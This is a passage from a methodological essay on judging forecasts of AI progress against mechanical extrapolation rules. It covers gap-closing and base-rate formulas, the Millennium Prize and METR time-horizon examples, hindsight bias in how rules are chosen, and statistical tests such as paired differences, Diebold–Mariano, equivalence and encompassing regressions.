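Benchmarks need a different version, because tripling a score of 60% makes no sense. The gap-closing rule assumes that a fixed share f of the distance to 100% disappears each year:

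next year's score = s + f(100 − s)

If a benchmark score starts at s% and a fraction f of the remaining gap to 100% closes each year, the forecast score after t years, in percent, is 100 − (100 − s)(1 − f)^t. With f = 0.5, a benchmark at 24% goes to 62%, then 81%, then 90.5%. The forecast can't exceed 100%. It needs only one past score, so it can be used on a benchmark published last month, for which no trend exists.

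The value of f can be a round number or an estimate from older benchmarks. If a typical leading benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in two years, its gap shrinks from 90 points to 10. That is a factor of nine in two years, or three per year, so f is two-thirds. This estimate is biased because people are more likely to remember benchmarks that AI systems mastered quickly. Using several values of f avoids relying on a single one.

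The gap-closing rule is most doubtful at low scores, because it predicts the largest gains where AI is doing worst. With f = 0.5, it predicts that a benchmark at 2% will rise to 51%, while the log-odds rule, using last year's growth from the example, predicts 4.5%. At 90% the two rules nearly agree, predicting 95.0% and 95.4%, because near the ceiling multiplying the odds by 2.32 is almost the same as dividing the gap by 2.32, which closes 57% of it. New, hard benchmarks therefore test the gap-closing rule best, and the results on real benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on how many of these the set contains.

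### Base rates and the Millennium problems

Some questions have no series of scores to extrapolate. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for solving each. In August and September 2025, the expert panel forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one by the end of 2027.

A base-rate rule can still give a forecast. If k similar events occurred in n years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

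P = 1 − (1 − k/n)^t

In the 25 years to 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which is a rate of 4% a year. September 2025 to the end of 2027 is 2⅓ years, so the chance that another is solved in that time is P = 1 − 0.96^2.33, or about 9%. This includes solutions by any means, so if anything it overstates the chance that AI solves one.

Human forecasts were similar. The experts' median was 10%, according to *Wave 2* (2025), the LEAP panel's report on that round of questions, and many of those who gave lower forecasts cited the record of one in 25 years. Todd's own forecast was 7%.

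AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in autumn 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

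A single solution would not have refuted the rule, because a 9% chance is too high to rule out luck. Two solutions are harder to put down to luck, since at 4% a year the chance of two or more in the whole period was about 0.4%. That figure assumes the solutions were independent, but both came from the same advance in AI. That advance is also why the rule failed. The 4% measured how fast human mathematicians solve these problems, and by 2026 they were no longer working alone. The solutions also surprised OpenAI, which had its model try all six open problems. Its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

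Extending the reference class, meaning the past events that count as similar, to the years before 2000 biases the estimated rate downwards. Mayland objected to starting the clock in 2000 because most of the problems are much older. He put their average age at about 100 years, with one solved, which gives a rate of roughly 1% a year and a forecast of about 2%. But the institute chose the problems because they had "resisted solution over the years", according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). A problem solved in 1950 could not be on the list, so the years before 2000 were bound to contain no solutions.

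Counting only AI's successes would have produced an even lower number, because there were none. An earlier question on the forecasting site Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, had a deadline of July 2025. The median forecast was 1%, and no AI solved one in time.

A high forecast required a different reference class, such as difficult mathematics tests that AI had failed and then passed a year or two later. The panel's optimists argued this way, citing gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One mathematician on the panel replied that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd likewise doubted that AI could go from solving problems with known answers to producing new insight. That doubt was reasonable in 2025,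 and counting past cases could not have settled it. The base-rate rule is mechanical only after someone has used judgment to choose a reference class.

Even within one class, a single event is very little data. If solutions arrive at random, one solution in 25 years is compatible with any true rate between about 0.1% and 22% a year, which gives forecasts from 0.2% to 41% for the panel's question. For rare events, it is more honest to run the rule with two or three classes and include an always-fast rule alongside them.

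The rule must also measure the same outcome that the question resolves on. The panel's question resolves on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, not on the existence of a proof. The institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and for the Poincaré conjecture the gap was more than seven. Mayland noticed this and gave 2% for 2027, though he gave 40% for 2030. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the institute called the Navier-Stokes problem "apparently" settled three days after the announcement but still lists it as active. The question could therefore resolve no at the end of 2027, more than a year after AI solved the problem. In that case, Mayland's 2% will have been an excellent forecast because he read the question carefully, not because of any view about AI.

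### From one number to a probability

The base-rate rule produces a probability, but the trend and gap-closing rules produce a single predicted value. Panelists gave either probabilities or a range, typically their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A rule's output has to be in the same form as the panelists' forecasts before anyone can compare them.

Read literally, the log-odds rule's forecast of 42% gives a 0% probability that the score will reach 50%. If the true chance is 40%, the rule will have an average Brier score of 0.40 on questions like this, while a person who says 40% will have 0.24. The person scores better even if their probability came from the same trend line, only because they allowed for the line being wrong.

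A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty in the rule's forecasts from its past errors. This involves running the rule on only the data available at an earlier date, then comparing its forecast with the actual result a year later. Repeating this for other dates and benchmarks gives a list of errors. These are best measured in log-odds, because a ten-point error is modest at 50% but very large at 95%.

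Suppose ten such tests gave these errors, where a positive number means the actual score was higher than the forecast: −0.9, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6. In log-odds, the new forecast of 42% is −0.31. Adding each error to it and converting back gives ten possible scores for next year: 23%, 31%, 35%, 40%, 42%, 47%, 52%, 60%, 69% and 78%. The first is below the current record of 24%, so the rule raises it to 24%. Four of the ten scores reach 50%, so the probability of reaching 50% is 40%. The median is 45%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are 35% and 60%.

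None of the ten reaches 80%, but ten tests are too few to justify a probability of zero. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the probability (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. The same correction should then apply at every threshold, which raises the 40% to 42%.

The list of past errors can mislead in three ways. Errors grow with the length of the forecast, so one-year tests are a poor guide to the error of a three-year forecast. Errors from the same year tend to be correlated, because a strong new model raises scores on many benchmarks at once. Ten errors from 2024 may carry hardly more information than one, and a rule that treats them as ten independent errors will produce overconfident forecasts. Finally, a new benchmark has no past errors, so the rule has to use errors from older benchmarks that may have behaved differently.

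A fitted line's interval is no substitute for its past forecast errors. The range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year from Ho and colleagues describes how precisely the data determine the past growth rate, but it doesn't include the chance that the rate will change. Past errors do include that chance, as long as some of the test dates fall just before a change.

The no-change rule needs separate treatment because, on a record score, each of its errors is a year's progress and so is never negative. Adding these errors to the latest score produces a forecast that assumes typical past progress, which may be a good baseline but is no longer a no-change rule. Anyone who wants to test forecasters against "nothing changes" should leave the errors out, although the rule will then give every new record a probability of zero.

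## Fixing the rules before the outcomes are known

A rule that runs without any judgment can still have hindsight built into it, because someone has to choose the benchmark, the scale, the period to fit, the starting value and, for a gap-closing rule, the growth share f. If that person already knows how fast AI progressed, the choices will probably reflect that knowledge, even unintentionally, and give the rule an advantage the forecasters did not have.

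Choosing the rule after the outcomes are known can bias the comparison in either direction. An analyst who tries many rules and reports the most accurate one makes the forecasters look worse than they were, because some of that rule's accuracy was luck. An analyst who reports a weak rule makes them look better.

Suppose ten rules are equally good, each with a long-run Brier score of 0.20, and luck on one set of questions moves each score by about 0.04 (one standard deviation). If their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.14 on average and the worst about 0.26. A group that scores 0.18 is better than all ten rules, with a true skill score of 0.10, but its skill score would be about −0.3 against the luckiest rule and about 0.3 against the unluckiest. Rules applied to the same questions tend to be lucky together, which reduces the problem. If their scores have a correlation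 of 0.75, the luckiest rule scores about 0.17, and the group's skill score against it is still negative, at about −0.06.

### Where hindsight gets in

Each row of the table changes only one choice in the rule. The first two rows are about FrontierMath, and the last two are about the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Choice | Options | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Linear or constant ratio | 61% or 84% | 94% |
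| Growth share | f = 0.5 or f = 0.96 | 63% or 94% | 94% |
| Starting value | Record on 30 November or 17 December 2024, plus 15.5 points for the year | 152 or 158 | 154 |
| Fitting period | Records since 2023 or since 2024 | 134 or 162 | 154 |

Progress was fast in these years, so the higher forecast came closer in every row except the starting value. The growth share is the easiest to abuse, because choosing the right f reproduces any single rise exactly. The starting value matters because OpenAI's o1 raised the record by almost six points on 17 December.

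The choice of benchmark can matter as much as any of these. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a recent speed-up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which was built from a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that AI companies have not focused on in training. They have put more effort into mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The benchmarks people remember in 2026 are likely to be those where that effort raised scores, so a set chosen from memory will favour always-fast rules.

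### The faster trend after 2024

The main example is the speed-up that began in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the index's 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, with a rise of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend, and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. These intervals are wide even with more than a year and a half of data after the bend, and someone writing a rule in mid-2024 had almost no such data.

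Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect such a change. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace never changed. In the real data they found a bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

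They also ran a backtest, a forecast made as if from an earlier date. A straight line extended from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose this "maximally pessimistic" date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Choosing a start date because of what happened next is also hindsight, though here it makes the rule look worse. Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, because the method dates from 2025 and 17 of the paper's benchmarks, nearly half, came out after September 2024.

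How large the error looks depends on the fitting period. Epoch's table of index scores allows a similar test, with a least-squares line through the records set before September 2024:

| Records used | Gain per year | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Since December 2021 | 8.3 | 144 |
| Since January 2023 | 3.1 | 134 |
| Since January 2024 | 19.8 | 162 |

The actual figure was 154. All three forecasts use the same scale, cut-off and formula, and each period can be justified. The longest uses the most data, the middle one starts with the GPT-4 era, and the shortest reflects current conditions.

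The forecast of 162 also relies on a score that is probably misdated. The table dates Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to May 2024 and gives it 132.3 points. A later table from Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, lists a May version with 127.2 points and a 24 September version with 132.7. So the high score probably belongs to a version that did not exist at the cut-off. With the later table, the same rule forecasts 148. One wrongly dated score moved the forecast by 14 points, almost a year of progress at the new pace.

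METR's time horizons allow a fairer test, because two rates were on record by March 2025. METR's first report, published that month, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling about every four months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, that faster rate rested on only six data points. The best model in the report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Projected forward nine months from that model, the seven-month rate gives a horizon of 2 hours 24 minutes and the four-month rate gives 4 hours 41 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released exactly nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 4 hours 49 minutes.

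The faster rate was almost perfect, but it would have been a bold choice in March 2025. Todd, for one, often split the difference between the old pace and the new one. A doubling time halfway between four and seven months would have given about 3 hours. He now says that he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. Scoring him against the four-month rate alone would penalise him for not knowing something that became clear only later. Scoring him against the seven-month rate alone would be too generous, since METR had already published the evidence for a faster one. A fair comparison includes both. (Whether choosing the right trend is itself expertise is a separate question.)

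### Straight lines and curves

Time horizons are usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. A line that curves upwards means each doubling takes less time than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

Even a straight-line extrapolation depends on which years of data it is fitted to. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In this version, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which would grow to about 19, 37 or 93 hours after a year at those three rates.

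The choice of curve widens the range further. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to the newer data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The table shows the average date each shape gives for AI reaching a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month, and on tasks that take 125 years.

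| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The differences are modest for the nearer milestone, apart from the S-curve, and grow to more than two years for the further one.

A baseline can also be fitted in two pieces. Epoch's April 2026 report compared eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking it against later data. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the three measures that had sped up. Several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Fitting the pair of lines also requires deciding which models count as reasoning models. For its September 2026 update, Epoch treated every model up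 to February 2025 as non-reasoning except seven that it listed by name, and every later model as reasoning. Nobody could have written that list in early 2024, though the division may be sensible.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the upward curves deserve. METR (2026) accepts the theoretical argument that an AI able to do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must eventually speed up. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton’s Shortform*, rejects the idea of an infinite horizon because it assumes perfect reliability. A system that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks should succeed less often at a ten-million-year task, even if that task is only ten of the shorter ones in a row. METR also objects that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will automate AI research, is very sensitive to how sharply the trend bends, and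 there is little data on that.

The measurements can't settle the dispute. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data hardly moved that date from the one set by the starting assumptions. A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly curved power law would fit all of it best. Refitting with the older data changed the results little. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for a superexponential curve on METR's own measure, but more support on a measure that compares AI with human reliability at each task length.

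There is also less data than the charts suggest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range with just 14 tasks in the original set. The newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. An upward curve should therefore be one of the rules tested, but not the only baseline, since the case for it rests more on an argument about AI than on its fit to the data.

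### A procedure

1. **Use only data published by the cut-off date, and keep a copy.** Data about an earlier period is not enough, because organisations revise it. When METR changed its task set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. That shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so a rule run on the revised data forecasts faster growth than anyone would have calculated before. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut some recent horizons by up to 20%. Benchmarks change too. According to a commenter on Hilton's page, GPT-5's score on FrontierMath was 32% before Epoch corrected errors in the problems and 55% afterwards.

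2. **Write the rule so that a clerk could run it.** "The trend continues" is not enough. Hilton quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who recalled that AI had moved each year to mathematics problems that take a person ten times as long, from five seconds to a minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes. Extending this, he expected a Millennium Prize Problem to fall in perhaps 2028. A commenter replied that with AI's accuracy held at about 83%, the last two steps took ten months in total. From July 2025 to September 2026, Brown's pace leads to problems of about 25 hours, and the commenter's to about 1,000. Brown had not fixed an accuracy level, and the commenter chose 83% after AI had solved the problem. A clerk would have needed that number in advance.

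3. **Register the rule with the questions.** The organisers should post the instruction, the data and the resulting forecasts somewhere public and dated, ideally before anyone starts forecasting. Posting the numbers matters most, because it exposes any gap in the instruction while there is still time to fix it. The registration should also cover foreseeable trouble, such as a benchmark closing or its owner rescoring old models.

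4. **Report a small family of rules.** For benchmarks, this might be the no-change rule, linear and log-odds trends fitted to one year and to three, and gap-closing rules with f at one-third, one-half and two-thirds. That makes eight. If the organisers want a headline result, they should name the main rule when they register. Epoch did something similar in its comparison of eight curves by choosing in advance to judge them mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. A larger family covers more possibilities but also gives luck more chances.

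5. **Correct for selection if the best rule is singled out.** Suppose the best of eight rules beats the forecasters by a margin that a single rule would reach by luck 3% of the time. A simple correction multiplies this by the number of rules, giving 24%, which is weak evidence. This is too strict when the rules are similar. An alternative is to pick the best rule on half the questions and score it on the other half, if there are enough questions. A claim that the forecasters beat *every* rule in the family needs no correction, because they had to pass all eight tests.

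### When the forecasts are old

Most existing AI forecasts came without a registered rule, and it is too late to add one. The best substitute is a rule that somebody published before the cut-off for another purpose. METR's seven-month doubling time is a good example because it has a date and a formula, and METR published it without knowing the outcome. The faster rate in the same report should be used alongside it.

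Earlier versions of the data may also still be available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the original series next to the current one, with the raw data and code. An analyst can use the original series for forecasts made in 2025 and check whether the revised one changes the result. This works for the Epoch index only from late 2025, when the index began, so any "forecast" from it with an earlier date contains some hindsight.

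If a rule needs a setting such as f or a fitting period, the analyst can choose the value that worked best on questions that had resolved before the cut-off. This keeps the outcomes under test out of the calculation, though it doesn't remove hindsight completely, since the analyst still decides which old questions to use. Having a colleague who hasn't seen the results choose the value is only a partial safeguard, because anyone who follows AI knows that progress was fast in 2025 and 2026.

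Finally, the analyst can run every rule that a reasonable person might have written at the time and report the whole range of scores. If the forecasters beat the best of these rules, hindsight can't explain their success, because choosing a rule with hindsight could only have helped the rule. If they lose to the worst, a badly chosen baseline can't explain their failure. If they score in between, the verdict depends on which rule the reader would have picked beforehand, and the analyst should report it as undecided.

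## Scoring groups against the rules

People and extrapolation rules should answer the same questions from the same information and be scored the same way. Small departures from this can change the ranking. When Metaculus compared AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters in 2024, one bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the professionals. One reason was that the bot gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, which it won. This error lowered the bot's rank among the bots, but it didn't count in the other comparison because the professionals hadn't answered that question.

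The cut-off date can matter as much. ForecastBench shows its participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The copier line* reports that, on 3,175 resolved questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.084, while the price on the due date scored 0.077. A rule that copied the later price would have a 9% lower error only because its information was ten days newer. If people answered over several weeks, the analyst can run each rule on data from the first day and again on data from the last. If the conclusion is the same, the exact date doesn't matter.

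Questions with distant deadlines should also go unscored until those deadlines, because they can resolve yes early but can't resolve no early. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions of the form "Will X occur before 2034?", each with a 20% chance of resolving yes at some point in the ten years. After one year, about two have resolved, both yes. On those two, a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 and one who correctly said 20% scores 0.64. After ten years, with 20 yeses and 80 noes, the first still scores 0.25 but the second scores 0.16. Early results on long-range AI milestones will favor optimists in the same way, so Metaculus left questions out of its analysis until their scheduled date.

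### Missing answers and mixed units

Unlike rules, people skip questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. The simplest remedy is to score the rule separately for each person, on only the questions that person answered, and use the difference between the two scores. Someone who picked easy questions is then compared with a rule scored on the same easy questions.

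People can still pick the questions on which they have an edge. To test them on the whole set, the analyst can fill in each question they skipped with the rule's forecast, so that their score and the rule's are equal on that question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) filled in an AI model's missing answers with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on questions generated from datasets. Using 50% can penalize the model heavily, because it gets a Brier score of 0.25 on a question where an ordinary base-rate rule might get only 0.05.

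Comparing two groups is harder when they answered different questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, adjust each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For some questions they estimate the difficulty with a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's effect and a question's effect. This method relies on overlap between the questions that forecasters answered, but GPT-4.5 had answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, so the two could be compared only through other models. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving AI systems against a human result from 2024. A mechanical rule can partly correct for the difference in questions, because anyone can run it on both sets and compare each group's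 lead over it, though the rule may suit one set better than the other.

The size of an error on a numerical question depends on the units. If a group misses a benchmark score by 8 points and a company's revenue by $20 billion, the squared errors are 64 and 400 with revenue in billions, but 64 and 400 million with revenue in millions. Dividing each error by the rule's typical past error on that quantity puts the two on one scale. The divisor should not be the rule's error on the question being scored, since that can be close to zero by luck.

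Another option is to split each numeric question into several yes/no questions, as Metaculus did for its bots ("Will US GDP be >2%?", "Will US GDP be >4%?"). The answers are related, so Metaculus gave each question in a group of N a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). A group of three counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of six as 2.4.

The penalty for a percentile forecast is its distance from the outcome times a weight. For the 25th percentile, the weight is 0.25 if the outcome is higher and 0.75 if it is lower. For the 75th percentile these weights are swapped, and for the median both are 0.5. The FrontierMath result was 94%, so a panelist whose 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 50%, 60% and 75% gets penalties of 11, 17 and 14.25, an average of 14.1. The linear trend rule's single forecast of 61% counts as all three percentiles, and its average penalty is 16.5. The panelist does better despite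 a slightly lower median because the wide range put the 75th percentile closer to the result.

### Individuals, medians and rules

If you average a crowd's predictions, the result will usually be more accurate than almost all of the individual forecasts, as Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, puts it. There is an exact version for squared errors:

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts

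The spread is the variance of the forecasts around their average. Suppose three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance. This relationship isn't guaranteed for medians, but they usually behave similarly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

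A mechanical rule is a single forecaster, so it doesn't get this benefit. When a group's median beats one rule, the median may be the better forecast to use, but the group's typical member may still be less accurate than the rule. It therefore helps to also score each member against the rule, and the group's median against the median of a few rules. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench results raised the same objection about AI, arguing that one model should be compared with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

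Comparing two groups' medians can also be unfair if one median combines more answers than the other. In the ForecastBench survey, the public's median combined an average of 49 answers per question, while the superforecasters' median combined only eight. To let both groups benefit equally from averaging, an analyst could draw eight members of the public at random for each question, score their median, and repeat this many times.

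### The average paired difference

The group's lead over the rule is the rule's squared error minus the group's, averaged over all questions. It is positive if the group did better. Its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences and N is the number of questions.

Pairing matters because a surprising outcome hurts everyone at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the relation

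SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

If two forecasters' scores each have a standard error of 0.02 and the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.028. In ForecastBench's first results, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.093 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.112) and the public's scored 0.107 (0.090 to 0.125). The intervals overlap a lot, but the paired comparison gave a p-value of 0.009, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally accurate.

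Ten questions are far too few to show that a group beats the rule, even if the group gives every event that happened a higher probability than every event that didn't. Group C in the ten-question example, with its forecasts of 70% and 30%, lost 0.05 to the 80% rule on each of eight questions and gained 0.55 on each of the other two. Its average lead is 0.07 per question with a standard error of 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.25.

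For separate questions like these, the Diebold–Mariano test is practically the same as an ordinary paired t-test. Economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano designed it in 1995 for series of forecasts, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives a version for probabilities. It matters when forecasts overlap. Someone who forecasts a benchmark every quarter, a year ahead, will make the same mistake several times if a breakthrough arrives. The test allows for this in the standard error:

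DM = average difference ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/N]

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is their covariance with the differences k periods earlier, and h is the forecast horizon in periods. In short series, the test too often indicates a difference where none exists. A standard correction, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies to Canadian unemployment and inflation, multiplies DM by √[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N)/N]. With three years of quarterly forecasts, each a year ahead, N is 12 and h is 4, so the statistic shrinks by 29%. This correction may not be enough, because Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimated variance in such cases is often negative, so no standard error can be calculated.

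A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a group's lead by resampling the questions. Each round draws N questions at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and calculates the group's lead on them. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the leads form the interval. Questions that share a cause should be drawn together as a block. Metaculus expected the bootstrap to be more conservative than the t-test but found the opposite. For a bot with only five questions (after weighting), the t-test's interval ran from −115 to 130 on Metaculus's scoring scale, while the bootstrap's ran from −4 to 10. The bootstrap can only draw outcomes already in the sample, and a sample of five rarely includes a disastrous one. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard.

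### Failing to beat a rule and equalling it

A test may find no significant difference between two forecasting methods because they are equally accurate or because there is too little data to detect a difference. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares neural networks with a no-change rule for the S&P 500 stock index over 966 trading days. The rule was slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. The paper concludes that the data could not show a meaningful difference either way, and does not claim that the networks matched the rule.

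The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar result. Its tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for the top AI system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three others. Parity may well be correct, but these p-values can't establish it because they don't measure how large a difference in accuracy is still consistent with the data.

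An equivalence test checks whthe lead is too small to matter. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be negligible, and then checks whether the 90% interval for the lead lies entirely inside it. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge of the margin. The table uses a margin of 0.02 in either direction.

| Group's lead over the rule | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict |
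|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.005 | −0.008 to 0.008 | Equivalent |
| 0.000 | 0.020 | −0.033 to 0.033 | Undecided |
| 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.018 | Group better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.038 | Group better |

The first two rows have the same lead, which isn't statistically significant in either, but only the first row supports the claim that the rule did as well as the people. For a null model, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a rule that beats the winning group explains that group's win over its rival at least as well as a rule that ties with it. The margin should be set in advance, like the rules, because a wide enough margin would make any rule count as equivalent to any group. A sensible choice is a small fraction of the winning group's lead over the losing group.

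### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed to detect a true gap is roughly

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ gap]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If s is 0.2 and the true gap is 0.03, N is (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03)², or about 350 questions. Halving the gap quadruples this to about 1,400. With the 50 questions of a typical tournament, the gap would have to be about 0.08 to have the same chance of being detected. Showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a gap of the same size, about 380 for an 80% chance of success if the group and the rule are equal and the margin is 0.03.

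These numbers depend heavily on s, which is smaller when the two forecasts are similar. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' median beat the market price on the due date by 0.017 on 57 questions (interval 0.002 to 0.035, uncorrected for the other entries tested). That implies an s of about 0.065, at which 37 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.03. A bold always-fast rule differs much more from people's forecasts, and Group C's differences from the 80% rule had a standard deviation of 0.25.

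A simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compared a perfect forecaster, who always reported the true probability, with forecasters whose answers included random noise. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. The simulated questions were all independent, which benchmark questions rarely are, so a real comparison needs more questions.

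### Whether the group adds anything to the rule

The average difference shows which forecast was more accurate. An encompassing test asks something else, whether the group's forecasts contain useful information that the rule's lack. It fits a line through all the questions:

y − r = a + b(g − r)

Here y is the outcome (1 or 0), r is the rule's forecast and g is the group's. The left side is the rule's error, and g − r is the group's disagreement with the rule. The slope b measures whether the rule tends to be too low where the group forecasts higher and too high where the group forecasts lower.

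If b is near 0, the group's disagreements with the rule didn't predict the rule's errors, and anyone with the rule could ignore the group. If b is near 1, the disagreements were right in direction and size, and the group's forecast can replace the rule's, apart from any constant correction a. If b is between 0 and 1, a mixture of the two forecasts works best. If b is above 1, the group was right to disagree but didn't go far enough, as with Group C, whose slope against the 80% rule is 2.5.

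A group can tie with a rule and still add information. For example, a test might include equal numbers of four kinds of benchmark. The rule uses past trends, while the group ignores them but knows where AI companies are focusing their work.

| Kind of benchmark | Share that reach the milestone | Rule | Group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trend, companies focus on it | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
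| Fast trend, no focus | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| Slow trend, companies focus on it | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Slow trend, no focus | 20% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Brier score | | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.216 |

The group's skill score against the rule is zero, yet averaging the two forecasts beats both. The slope b is 0.5 because, when two different forecasts have equal squared error and neither is biased, the best mixture of this kind weights them equally. With 100 questions, the standard error of b here would be about 0.22, so the data would probably be enough to show that b is above zero. Comparing average scores could not show an advantage for the group, because the group and the rule score equally well.

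The intercept a absorbs a constant leaning. If a group is 10 points more bullish than the rule on every question, g − r never varies and there is no slope to estimate. The test is therefore useful for separating insight from disposition, except when the rule is overconfident. Suppose a rule gives probabilities of 90% and 10% where the true frequencies are 70% and 30%. A group that forecasts 50% on every question gets a slope of 0.5 with no information, because moving towards 50% corrects the rule's overconfidence.

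Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, analyse this problem. They define encompassing through a more general regression,

y = a + b₁r + b₂g

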